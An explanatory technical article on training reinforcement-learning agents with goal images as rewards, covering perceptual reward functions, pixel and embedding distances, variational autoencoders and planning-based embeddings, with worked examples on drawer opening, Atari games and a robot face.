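# Goal images as rewards: training agents by how closely what they see matches a picture

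## Rewarding an agent for what the camera shows

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by trial and error. After each step the program receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Usually the reward is hand-written, meaning that a designer writes a formula to compute it from quantities inside the task, such as the position of an object or the angle of a joint. The alternative is to supply a goal image, which is a picture of the finished task, and to reward the program for making its camera's view look more like that picture.

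Engineers have steered robots towards target images since at least the 1990s, using a technique called visual servoing. Two early papers tried to turn the idea into a reward. *Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) compared two images by a fixed procedure, and *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) trained a network to match two kinds of image. The 2016 paper motivates the idea with a robot that folds origami. Without a target image, a designer would have to define correctness separately for every figure, and it is not obvious which variables to use, whereas a photograph of a finished crane is easy to get.

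### One robot and one drawer

Suppose a robot arm has to open a closed drawer. The arm and the program that controls it are the agent, and everything else is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. In this example, the observation is the image from its camera and the action is a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in most current work it is a neural network. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the drawer closed and ends when the arm succeeds or reaches a time limit of, say, 100 steps.

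Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent earns a single reward of 1 when the drawer opens. Opening it at step 20 gives a return of 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, and opening it at step 100 gives about 0.37. The faster policy therefore scores higher, even though the reward has no term for speed.

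*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the observation from the state of the world in its definition of the problem. A drawer is open by some number of centimetres whether or not the camera has a clear view of it. A hand-written reward uses that distance directly, while a goal-image reward has to rely on what the camera shows.

### The reward as a formula

Let d be the distance in metres by which the drawer has come out. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) sets the target at 0.45 m and counts the drawer as open within 0.05 of that. The simplest reward built on this test is

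r = 1 if |0.45 − d| ≤ 0.05, and r = 0 otherwise.

A reward given only for opening the drawer is hard to misread, but it is also hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and may never touch the handle, in which case every episode returns zero and gives the training procedure nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress. The task reward in *HYPERmotion* (2024) is 0.7a + da + d, where d is how far the drawer has been pulled out, and a is 0.5 when the two halves of the gripper sit above and below the handle and 0 otherwise. Getting the gripper around the handle of a closed drawer yields 0.35. Pulling the drawer out by 0.4 yields 0.95 if the gripper is still around the handle, and only 0.4 if it isn't.

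Rewards are often longer than this. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, print the full reward for a drawer task in the simulator Isaac Gym. It uses the positions of the hand, both fingers and the handle, compares the orientation of the hand and drawer, and subtracts a penalty for large actions. Six weights balance the terms. The reward adds bonuses when the drawer's displacement passes 0.01, 0.2 and 0.39. The whole reward drops to −1 if a finger strays too far past the handle, in order to prevent "bad style", according to a comment in the code.

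Lee and colleagues also had twelve graduate students write rewards for this task. Each student wrote a function, trained a policy, watched the videos and revised. Two of the twelve final versions had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. When the researchers trained policies on the students' rewards alone, with a standard algorithm, the average score over the middle half of the runs was 0.44, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score achieved with the benchmark's own reward. The students had little time, and an expert with a week would presumably do better, but the students had some background in machine learning or robotics and the task involved only one drawer. A post from the Stanford AI Lab also uses cabinet opening as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write, and adds that the formula is even harder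 to write if it must work across different cabinets.

A physical robot also has to work out d and the position of its gripper. Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, reward a robot for moving its gripper towards a reference position, and they have to assume reliable estimates of the gripper's position and orientation. Hand-written rewards are still used despite these problems. The open-drawer reward in *FOCUS* (2026), for example, starts from the distance between the handle and the gripper.

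### The reward as a comparison of pictures

Now open the drawer by hand, take a photograph through the robot's own camera, and close the drawer again. The photograph is the goal image g. If oₜ is the observation at step t, the reward becomes

rₜ = similarity(φ(oₜ), φ(g)),

where φ is a function that turns an image into a list of numbers. The formula has three parts: the observation, the goal image, and the comparator, which takes the two images and returns a score. The comparator covers both φ and the similarity measure applied to its output. Most of the methods in this field differ in the comparator. They also differ in where the goal image comes from. A photograph from the robot's own camera is a same-domain goal; a frame from a video of a human hand, or a sketch of an open drawer, is a cross-domain goal.

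The formula version of the reward needs d at every step, the target of 0.45 and its tolerance, and, in the forms people train with, the position of the handle and a set of weights. The picture version instead needs a photograph of an open drawer, so somebody must already have opened the drawer once or found a usable picture of an open one. It also needs a camera with a view of the drawer throughout training and a comparator whose score goes up as the drawer comes out.

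Much of the difficulty now lies in meeting that last requirement. The photograph probably shows no robot arm, since a person opened the drawer. During training the arm is in the picture, often in front of the handle, and a comparator that responds to the arm as strongly as to the drawer will lower the score just when the robot does the right thing. The formula avoids this problem because the designer decided in advance that d matters and the lighting does not. With a goal image, nobody has made that decision explicitly, so the comparator has to separate what matters from what doesn't.

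### Embeddings

The encoder φ, nowadays nearly always a neural network, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It is meant to give nearby embeddings to images that agree in the things that matter. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose an encoder produces just three, giving the goal image (4, 0, 3), a view of the closed drawer (0, 4, 3) and a view of the half-open drawer (3, 2, 3).

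One way to score a view is by the negative of its straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the goal, so that closer views score higher. The closed drawer differs from the goal by 4 in each of the first two numbers, so its distance is √(16 + 16), about 5.66. The half-open drawer's distance is √(1 + 4), about 2.24. The rewards are therefore −5.66 for closed, −2.24 for half open and 0 for a perfect match. Another way is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives 9 for closed, 21 for half open and 25 for the goal with itself. Dividing each dot product by the product of the two lists' Euclidean lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 0.36, 0.90 and 1, in the same order.

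All three measures rank the views in the same order here, but they are not interchangeable. The dot product grows with the size of the numbers, so an observation with embedding (6, 4, 6), which points in the same direction as the half-open drawer, would score 42, higher than the goal image itself. The sign of the reward also affects which policy earns the highest return. Suppose the episode ends as soon as the drawer is open, and the reward is the cosine similarity. A robot that opens the drawer within 20 steps collects a return of at most about 18, even if every step scores a full 1. A robot that leaves the drawer half open for all 100 steps collects 0.90 per step, for a return of about 57. With negative distance as the reward, every step short of the goal earns a negative reward, so finishing early is the better policy. Letting every episode run to its full length also removes the problem,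 but someone has to notice the problem first, because it isn't visible in the goal image.

Researchers rarely train an encoder from scratch. They usually start with one pretrained on a large general collection of images, commonly CLIP or DINO. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from pairs of pictures and captions to give a picture and its matching caption nearby embeddings. DINO, released by Facebook's AI researchers the same year, learned from pictures without captions or labels, by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Asayesh and colleagues describe a robot-learning method that uses DINO's successor, DINOv2, to build an embedding space in which the robot earns reward for staying near demonstrated trajectories. CLIP and DINO are appealing because they can be used without training on this particular drawer, but that lack of training is also a reason to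 doubt that they will register the last five centimetres of its travel.

### Three neighbouring methods

In imitation learning, an expert performs the task and the agent learns to copy it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, says the training signal comes from the difference between the agent's behaviour and the expert's. For example, the expert might guide a robot arm through fifty drawer openings while a computer records the movements. A goal image shows only the open drawer, so the agent has to find the movements itself. This takes a lot of trial and error, but the result does not depend on the quality of demonstrations. Asayesh and colleagues had a simulated humanoid robot insert shapes into matching holes. A policy that copied demonstrations succeeded in 10% of attempts. Using that policy as a guide for reinforcement learning, with a reward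 for success, raised the success rate to 93%.

Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with demonstrations, but uses them to infer a reward, which the agent then maximises. So it does produce a reward function, as a goal-image method does. The difference lies in the evidence. Edwards and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that inverse reinforcement learning typically needs several demonstrations of a single task, where their own method specifies a goal with one picture. (Their comparator does need training beforehand, on many pictures.)

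Using a goal image as a reward is most easily confused with giving it to the policy as an input. In Murphy's diagram of an agent, the goal goes to the policy, which picks the next action, and to a separate comparison that computes the reward. These uses are independent. An engineer can give the policy a photograph of the open drawer and still compute the reward from d. The reward can also come from the photograph without the policy ever receiving it, which works if the robot has only one goal to learn. Only the use of the picture in the reward is relevant to whether the picture can replace the formula.

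### What "no hand-written parameters" can mean

The 2016 paper offers rewards "based on raw pixels rather than internal parameters". Such claims, which are also common in the later literature, conflate at least three things.

The access claim is that the reward can be computed without internal variables. This holds for the drawer photograph as it stands, because the score depends on two images, and someone who owns the robot but cannot read its software's variables could still compute it. Edwards and colleagues had such an end-user in mind in 2016. Researchers usually still read the internal variables to check whether the robot succeeded, but this check plays no part in training.

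The rewriting claim is that the reward function stays the same when the goal changes. To have the drawer closed instead of open, one would change only the photograph. Hand-written rewards are harder to reuse. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that the second version of Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, needed 50 mostly unique reward functions. The 2016 paper makes the full claim, that only the inputs should vary between tasks. The 2017 paper makes a narrower claim, because its reward stays fixed across goals but each new type of goal image requires training a new comparator.

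The tuning claim is that the method needs no labels and no adjustment for the particular task. This is the most demanding of the three claims, and neither early paper meets it. The 2017 method needs someone to supply matched pairs of images, each with one image from the agent's environment and the corresponding image from elsewhere. In 2016 Edwards and colleagues conceded that they had to set "quite a few parameters" for each task representation, but replied that these resemble any other learning parameters that might need tuning. That seems half right. A learning rate carries no information about the task, but choosing how finely to divide the picture requires knowing how large the relevant object appears on the screen, which is task knowledge.

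Edwards's (2019) dissertation, *Emulation and imitation via perceptual goal specifications*, defends a thesis that partly overlaps with these claims. It argues that visual goals are as straightforward to specify as domain-specific rewards, are more general, and equally enable an agent to complete the task. The last part is a separate, essential requirement. A comparator that returns zero for every pair of images uses no internal variables, never needs rewriting and has nothing to tune, but it would not teach an agent to open the drawer.

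## Perceptual Reward Functions: a fixed comparison of two images

In visual servoing, a controller compares a robot's current camera view with the desired view many times a second and moves the robot to shrink the difference. *Visual Servoing* (Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke, 2016) describes two basic forms. Image-based servoing measures the difference in the image itself, for example as the distance in pixels between where the corners of a box are and where they should be. Pose-based servoing first estimates the box's position in space and measures the difference there. Both forms need a model of how the robot's movements change the view, and often a program that finds the box in the image.

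The 2016 method of Edwards and colleagues also works by reducing the error between a camera image and a goal image. But it uses the error as a reward, so the agent finds the right movements by trial and error and needs no such model. A Perceptual Reward Function, as they call it, is

F = 1/e^D = e^(−D),

where D is a distance between the two images. A perfect match has D = 0 and earns 1. A distance of 0.5 earns 0.61, and a distance of 2 earns 0.14. Edwards and colleagues chose the exponential to avoid dividing by zero, which a reward of 1/D would do at a perfect match, and to separate the rewards of images at similar distances. It does the latter well only near the goal. Reducing D from 0.5 to 0 adds 0.39 to the reward, whereas reducing it from 5.5 to 5 adds about 0.003, so an agent that starts far from the goal gets very little for its first improvements.

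### From two images to one distance

The comparator has no trained parts. It first crops each image to the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its non-black pixels (an entirely black image stays as it is), then rescales one image to the size of the other. Afterwards, a large bird on the left of a black screen and a small bird on the right look nearly the same.

Next, the comparator computes a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) for each image. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced HOG in 2005 to detect people in photographs. The gradient at a pixel is the direction and strength of the change in brightness there, so strong gradients mark edges. HOG divides the image into cells and records the total strength of the gradients in each direction within each cell. The comparator joins these records into one list of numbers per image, and D is the Euclidean distance between the two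 lists.

A toy version has two cells and two directions. If the goal image has a vertical edge in the left cell and a horizontal edge in the right cell, its list is (1, 0, 0, 1). An observation with the correct left edge and an empty right cell has the list (1, 0, 0, 0), so D = 1 and the reward is 0.37. An observation with vertical edges in both cells has the list (1, 0, 1, 0), so D = √2 and the reward is 0.24. A wrong edge therefore lowers the reward more than a missing one, which makes the arm in front of the drawer a particular problem for this comparator.

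HOG features contain no colour, which helps when the two images come from different sources. Small shifts also don't change the features, because the histogram stays the same when an edge moves within its cell. Larger cells allow larger shifts, while smaller cells capture finer detail but take longer to compute.

The cropping rule works for drawings on a black background. A camera photograph has hardly any pure black pixels, so the rectangle around the non-black pixels would be the whole photograph and cropping would do nothing. Cropping can also remove the information that defines the task. If the goal image is a white dot in the top right corner of an otherwise black screen, a dot anywhere on the screen matches it perfectly after cropping. The paper's example of a location goal avoids this because the picture also shows walls, which keep the rectangle fixed.

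### Whole screens, windows and motion templates

The simplest goal image is a picture of the whole screen as it should look at the end. To make one, the designer has to know how everything in view should look, including things irrelevant to the task.

A window goal is only a fragment of the screen. At every step, a standard procedure called template matching slides the fragment across the observation to find the region that correlates with it best. The comparator then crops out that region and scores it with HOG features. This lets the designer specify that a robot should stand in a certain kind of corner without knowing the layout of the other walls.

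For a task defined by movement, Edwards and colleagues use a motion template, which compresses a sequence of frames into one picture. Aaron Bobick and James Davis had developed these templates to recognise human movements. To build one, a program subtracts each frame from the next and marks every pixel that changed by more than a threshold. Let σₜ be 1 for a marked pixel at step t and 0 for any other. The template's brightness μₜ at that pixel is then

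- τ, if σₜ = 1;
- 0, if σₜ = 0 and μₜ₋₁ < τ − δ;
- μₜ₋₁ otherwise.

The number τ is the current time and increases at each step, so recent movement is brighter than old movement. The number δ determines how long a trace lasts. Suppose δ = 2, τ = 1, 2, 3, 4 at four successive steps, and an eyebrow rises past three pixels, one per step, and then stops. After the third step, the pixels have brightness 1, 2 and 3 from bottom to top. At the fourth step nothing moves, and the lowest pixel drops to 0 because 1 is less than 4 − 2. The other two keep their values. The template therefore gets brighter in the direction of the movement. Since HOG features record the direction in which brightness changes, they record which way each part of the face moved.

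This is why a video of a person can set a goal for a robot. Skin, lighting and the shape of the face leave almost no trace in the template, and cropping and rescaling remove most of the difference in size. The template still shows that something near the top moved up and something near the bottom stretched. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a video of an animal or a cartoon character might also work for some robots. In *Transferring Agent Behaviors from Videos via Motion GANs*, Edwards and Isbell (2017) add that motion templates give a denser reward, which guides the agent during the movement as well as at its end.

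However, the method relies on a designer to match the person to the robot. The match works because both faces have eyebrows above a mouth, and because the designer chose to compare movement rather than appearance. Edwards and colleagues described the correspondence as "hand-specified" in 2017, and Edwards called the similarity metric "hand-defined" in her dissertation.

### Two games and a robot face

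Edwards and colleagues tested each kind of goal on a different task. On each task they also trained an agent with a hand-written reward, and they aimed to match its behaviour rather than to learn faster. All the agents used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes an image and estimates the expected return from each possible action. In the two games, the input at each step was a blend of 30% of the current screen and 70% of the previous blend, so that moving objects left a trail that showed their direction.

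In the game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a pellet into a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when the pellet hits it. The goal image was a black screen made in a paint program, chosen because the task is to make things disappear. A black image has no edges, so its HOG list is all zeros, and D is the length of the observation's list, treated as a vector. The reward in effect measures how little is left on the screen. The paddle stays in view, so no screen in the game can match the goal completely, but the reward still works as long as fewer bricks give a smaller D.

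The hand-written reward for Breakout was 1 for each brick hit. The agent trained on it did well at first and then got worse, while the agent trained on the black screen reached a higher score, close to the best possible. Edwards and colleagues say they probably needed to tune the learning rate for the hand-written version, so the result shows that the black screen can work but is weak evidence that it works better than the hand-written reward.

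In Flappy Bird, the player flaps a bird's wings to steer it through gaps between pipes. The researchers made a window goal by opening a screenshot in the paint program and dragging the bird into a gap. Their hand-written reward gave 1 whenever the bird was between pipes and 0.1 for each step, and subtracted 1 for a crash. The agent with the window goal again scored higher.

The third task used a simulation of the face of Kobian, a humanoid robot from Waseda University. The agent had to learn a happy and a surprised expression. It had 13 actions, which moved different combinations of 24 points on the eyebrows and mouth, except for one that left the face unchanged so the agent could stop when it had finished. One agent received a hand-written reward that measured the distance between these points and their positions on a target face. A second agent received a same-domain goal, a motion template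 made by posing the simulated face. A third received a cross-domain goal, a template computed from the Cohn-Kanade database of videos of people making facial expressions.

The agents that used the hand-written reward or the simulator's own template converged on the correct expressions. With the human videos, the agent converged for surprise but not for happiness, although its policy for happiness seemed to be approaching a particular set of actions. The researchers also inspected the faces, since a high reward does not prove that an expression is right. The agent had learned the main features of both expressions from the human videos. The happy face had a wide, slightly open mouth, and the surprised face had raised eyebrows and a vertically stretched mouth.

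A further check supports this. The researchers measured the distance between the human templates and the movements of the two agents that had trained without them, and found that it fell as the agents learned. Neither agent was rewarded for resembling a person, so the human templates must have something in common with the intended expressions. The evidence would be stronger if the robot's surprised face were closer to the human surprise template than to the happy one, because the fall in distance could partly reflect a change from random movements to any orderly expression.

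The agents on this task differed in their inputs as well as their rewards, which complicates the comparison with the hand-written reward. The agent with the hand-written reward received the current image of the face, while the agents with motion templates received their own template so far.

### Rewards for staying alive

Because e^(−D) is positive for every D, the agent receives a positive reward at every step. In Breakout and Flappy Bird the episode ends when the agent dies, so an agent that survives longer collects more reward, whatever is in the goal image. If a broken comparator returned 0.3 for every screen, then with the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, a bird that crashed after 50 steps would collect about 12, and one that survived for 5,000 steps would collect about 30. Since hitting a pipe ends the episode, the agent could learn to fly through the gaps from a reward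 that contains no information about birds or pipes.

Edwards and colleagues recognised that the agent would have a reason to stay alive even with a poor similarity metric. They therefore played both games themselves, picked out the screens with the highest and lowest rewards, and judged that the comparator had rewarded relevant states appropriately.

This rules out the broken comparator, since the top and bottom of the scale are in the right order, but it doesn't show that the agent learned from that order. Two screens per game also tell us little about the middle of the range, where an agent spends much of its training. A more direct test would be to train another agent on a constant reward and check whether it plays worse. The paper compares the goal-image agents only with agents that had hand-written rewards.

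Later work suggests that a constant reward would do well. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda and colleagues, 2018) reports that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2016 experiment used a different implementation of the game and stopped each episode after 100 steps. The black screen may well have helped, since its reward goes up as the bricks disappear, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the reward for survival. The goal image's benefit is more doubtful in Flappy Bird, because the score counts pipes passed and a bird passes them by staying alive.

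The same problem appears in a branch of imitation learning where a network called a discriminator scores how much the agent's behaviour looks like an expert's. One common form of this reward is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, argue that it rewards the agent for surviving, regardless of how the discriminator scores its actions. This makes it hard to tell whether good performance comes from what the discriminator has learned.

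If a task ends when the agent succeeds, a positive reward instead discourages the agent from finishing, as with the half-open drawer. *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) had already described this as the problem of "positive circuits". People who train an agent by hand tend to give mostly positive rewards, so an agent that gives future rewards a high weight can do better by going round in circles than by reaching the goal.

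Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out how highly the agent must value the future for this to happen. In their idealised case, the agent earns R for each action an expert would take and 0 for any other, and the episode ends when it completes the expert's path. Consider an agent one step from the end. Finishing earns R now and nothing afterwards. Alternatively, the agent can take a wrong action, then a right one, and keep alternating. This earns

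γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Looping is better than finishing when γ/(1 − γ²) is greater than 1, which is true for γ above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing. A goal-image reward would strengthen the incentive to loop, since F gives some reward even for the wrong actions.

Changing the formula to −D would keep the ranking of the screens and remove the reward for survival, but an agent in Flappy Bird might then crash early to avoid further penalties. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learned rewards, includes two small environments that expose both kinds of bias. In one, every step earns +1, so the agent should stay as long as possible. In the other, every step earns −1, so it should leave at once. *DERAIL* notes that a method with a built-in bias toward staying or leaving looks misleadingly good in the environment that suits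 it. Breakout and Flappy Bird both suit a method biased toward staying.

The Kobian face task does not have this problem, because every episode lasted 10 steps whatever the agent did. The agent could not earn more by surviving longer, so only the comparison of templates could favour one expression over another. The task is therefore the paper's best evidence that an agent can learn from a picture, though the results are less tidy than those from the games.

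The reward in Flappy Bird came from pixels alone, but the agent's training also relied on the game's internal variables. The game detects a crash from the positions of the bird and the pipes, and the agent gets that information when the episode ends. Burda and colleagues warn that such a signal can leak information about the true reward. They removed it in their own experiments, so that death became another change of screen. A robot in front of a drawer would have no equivalent signal unless somebody wrote a test for failure.

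### The numbers that remain

The designers still had to choose several settings for each task.

| Setting | Breakout | Flappy Bird | Kobian's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG cell size, as a fraction of the cropped image's height | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Maximum steps per episode | 100 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Increase in τ per step | not used | not used | 0.3 (human video), 0.4 (simulator) |
| δ at step t | not used | not used | (t + 1)/4 (human video), (t + 1)/3 (simulator) |

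The cell size affects both the scale of the reward and its tolerance for small shifts. Halving the width and height of the cells quadruples their number. If each cell contributes a similar difference, D doubles, and a reward of 0.61 falls to 0.37 for the same pair of images. Edwards and colleagues also set a maximum episode length, partly because an agent that could keep collecting positive rewards might never finish. They left a better solution to future work.

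Their reply, that these are learning parameters and not task parameters, fits some of the settings better than others. The 70% weight on earlier screens was the same in both games and looks like an ordinary learning parameter. τ and δ are harder to describe that way, because their values changed between the human videos and the simulator even though the robot and the two expressions were the same. They also count the cell size as an input, so that the reward function stays fixed across tasks. By that standard, the weights in a hand-written reward could also be inputs.

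Still, a person can choose all of these numbers by looking at pictures and watching the agent, whereas the hand-written reward for Kobian needed the coordinates of points on the face and their target positions.

Edwards and colleagues were more troubled by the HOG features. Researchers had adopted deep networks for reinforcement learning largely to avoid designing features by hand. Here the network that chose the actions learned its own features, but the reward used a fixed set. They conceded that this might seem to be "moving in the opposite direction of the field". Most later comparators use embeddings from a trained network instead.

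## Distance in pixels and distance in a learned embedding

The simplest comparator works directly on pixels, without extracting features. It subtracts the goal image from the observation pixel by pixel, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The reward is the negative of this pixel distance. Pixel distance is a poor guide to how far an object still has to move, though it seems a reasonable place to start for a same-domain goal, where both images come from the same camera.

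### A white square on a black grid

Suppose an image is 64 by 64 pixels and black (0) except for a white (1) square three pixels wide. The agent has to slide the square sideways to its place in the goal image. When the square is one pixel away, three white pixels should be black and three black pixels should be white, so the Euclidean distance between the images is √6, about 2.45. At two pixels away, it is √12, or 3.46. At three pixels, the two squares no longer overlap and the distance is √18, or 4.24. It is still 4.24 when the square is fifteen pixels away.

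If the square and the target don't overlap at the start, the agent earns the same reward whether it moves the square towards the target or away from it. It has to make them overlap by chance, just as an arm that earns nothing until a drawer opens has to open the drawer by chance.

Pixel distance can also reward the wrong outcome. If the agent pushes the square out of view, or covers it with something black, only nine pixels are wrong and the distance falls to 3, which is lower than if the square were two pixels from its target. If the lighting changes every pixel by 0.1, the distance is 6.4 even with the square in the right place.

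Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, found the same flat stretch in pixel distance in a simulated task where the agent pushes a ball around an arena. The arena is seen from above and has a wall across three quarters of the middle. On one successful run, the ball reached the goal after four seconds. The pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level until then, and it never reached zero afterwards because no later observation matched the goal image exactly. The researchers concluded that this distance would be hard to use as a reward, and trained an embedding that measures time steps instead.

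*Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) compares several distance measures on three pictures of a U-shaped maze. The pictures differ only in the position of a small green ball, and position a is much closer to b than to c.

| Distance measured by | a to b | a to c | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
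| Pixels | 4.102 | 4.178 | 0.982 |
| Plain autoencoder embedding | 0.180 | 0.0153 | 11.76 |
| Embedding trained with a model of movement | 1.092 | 2.255 | 0.484 |

Pixel distance hardly separates the two cases. The plain autoencoder gets them backwards, placing c almost twelve times closer to a than b is. The last embedding, which Zhao and colleagues propose, gets the order right. Its network is also trained to reconstruct the picture, but it must predict the next embedding from the current one and the agent's action as well, which ties the embedding to how the ball can move. Three pictures can't show how often a plain autoencoder makes this mistake, and the true distance in the table is a straight line that ignores the maze's walls. Still, the example shows that replacing pixels with an embedding can make the comparison worse.

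Pixel distance sometimes works reasonably well, as it did on a simulated rope task, but most researchers who use goal images have looked for an embedding in which distance better reflects progress on the task.

### Training an embedding to rebuild the picture

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into an embedding, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from it. Training needs only images, with no labels or rewards. In the best case, the embedding of a picture of a white square records where the square is, because that is the most compact way to describe the picture. Distance between embeddings would then measure distance between positions, and the flat stretch would disappear.

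A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a penalty. For each image the encoder produces a mean and a spread, and the decoder works from a random point drawn from that range. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × D,

where D measures how far the encoder's ranges stray from a standard bell curve centred on zero, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Because the decoder must cope with any point in the range, neighbouring points tend to produce similar pictures. The penalty keeps the embeddings packed together, so a random point drawn from the bell curve usually decodes to a plausible image.

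Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used a VAE both to score a robot and to invent goals for it to practise on. They first collected images while the robot moved at random, 10,000 of them for most tasks, and trained the VAE on these. In each practice episode, the program drew a random embedding and treated it as the goal. The reward was

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖,

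where e is the encoder, s is the observation and g is the goal. Since this reward depends only on two embeddings, the program could also take a movement from an old episode, swap in another goal and recompute the reward, so one movement gave practice at many goals. After training, a user could supply a real goal image. The policy received the goal as an input here, as well as being scored against it.

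Nair and colleagues compared different distances as rewards on a simulated task in which an arm pushes a puck, keeping the rest of the method fixed. The agent learned faster with embedding distance than with pixel error. They also tried giving more weight to the numbers in the embedding for which the encoder estimated less uncertainty. This weighting has a neater justification in probability theory, but plain Euclidean distance did much better. They suspected that the uncertainty estimates were sometimes so small that tiny differences produced enormous rewards.

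On a physical Sawyer robot arm, their method learned from about 25,000 samples to push a puck. Over 15 test runs it left the puck 4.5 cm from the goal on average, against 14.9 cm for an earlier method that used pixel error as its reward. The reward explains only part of that gap, because the earlier method also fed raw images to its policy and reused old episodes differently. The comparison in simulation better isolates the effect of the reward.

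In simulation, the method came close to an agent that had a hand-written reward and access to the true positions, and it did better than that agent with two pucks on the table. Nair and colleagues attribute this to local optima in the hand-written reward, situations where any small change lowers the score although the task is unfinished. Their policy also worked when the number of pucks varied from zero to two. A formula over coordinates has to account for each puck, but an image has the same number of pixels however many pucks it shows.

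*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) still uses the basic recipe. It trained a VAE with 16 numbers per embedding on the images an agent sees as it learns, and rewarded the agent with the negative distance to a goal image in that embedding space. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, picked the goal image from the agent's own observations and replaced it whenever it found a better one. The agent's success rate averaged about 95% over seven simulated tasks. On the drawer-opening task, it clearly beat an agent trained on the simulator's hand-written reward. That other agent sometimes learned to reach the drawer without pulling the handle.

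The moving goal probably helps the VAE. Early in training, the target image shows a result only slightly better than what the agent already achieves, so the agent rarely has to rely on the distance to a very different picture. The goal image also shows the arm roughly where it needs to be, which avoids the mismatch with a photograph of a drawer that a person opened. Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity could still be a poor measure of progress in some settings.

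### Why reconstruction can lose a small object

A VAE has no information about which object matters. It saves reconstruction error wherever it can, and large things offer the biggest savings.

The white square shows how this can go wrong. Suppose β is 1 and the reconstruction error is half the sum of the squared pixel differences, a common form. A decoder that always draws a black screen gets nine pixels wrong, for an error of 4.5. Drawing the square correctly requires information about which of 62 × 62 = 3,844 positions it occupies. If all positions are equally common, encoding that information adds an average penalty of at least the natural logarithm of 3,844, about 8.3. The total loss is therefore lower when the network leaves the square out. If the square were ten pixels wide, a black screen would give an error of 50 and encoding the position would add a penalty of only about 8, so the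 network would record it.

Lowering β reduces the penalty for encoding small objects. At β = 0.1, the value Zakharov and Whiteson use, the penalty in the example drops to about 0.8 and the small square is worth including. But a lower β also reduces the penalty for encoding shadows and camera noise, which then contribute to the distance. β doesn't distinguish details that matter to the task, such as a puck, from those that don't, such as a shadow. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) points out that reconstruction can reward faithful encoding of details that are irrelevant to the task.

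### Training an embedding so that planning works

In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) dropped reconstruction because, they argued, an encoder trained to reconstruct images can store variables that are useless for planning and discard ones that are not visually prominent. They instead trained the encoder on whether its distances lead to the right actions.

The method needs an encoder f and a second network that predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and an action. Given a starting image and a goal image, the program makes a plan as follows:

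1. It encodes both images and picks a random sequence of actions.
2. It predicts, action by action, the embedding at which this sequence would end.
3. It measures the distance from there to the goal's embedding.
4. It adjusts every action slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, then returns to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

An expert's demonstration supplies the correct actions for the same pair of images. Training compares the plan with these actions and traces the error back through every round of planning to adjust both networks. If the embedding placed two positions on opposite sides of a wall close together, the plan would lead into the wall and differ from the expert's actions, and training would push the two embeddings apart. The embedding learns to represent an object if the expert's actions depend on it, even if the object covers few pixels.

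Srinivas and colleagues then discarded the planner and used distance in the encoder's embedding as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a simulated arm that had to reach targets among obstacles, agents trained with this reward succeeded in about 70% of attempts. Embeddings from two standard imitation-learning networks gave under 5%, and no other method tested, including a VAE trained on the demonstration images, exceeded about 51%. The agents also outperformed the expert on this harder arrangement of obstacles, so the reward allowed them to do more than copy the expert.

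The embedding also worked for robots that had not supplied the demonstrations. An embedding trained on arms with three and four segments could reward an arm with five, and one trained on a simple moving dot could guide a four-legged robot around obstacles. In these experiments, a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal did poorly because it ignored the obstacles, but a careful designer would have used the length of the path. The comparison was harder on a pushing task, where the learned reward came close to a well-shaped hand-written one that used the true positions of the object and the goal.

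These results required many demonstrations with every action recorded. One of the models for the arm used 40,000, which a program could generate because the task was simulated. In the most ambitious test, with a simulated humanoid, the researchers also read the humanoid's position from the simulator and drew a dot there, so that the encoder received the kind of picture it had trained on.

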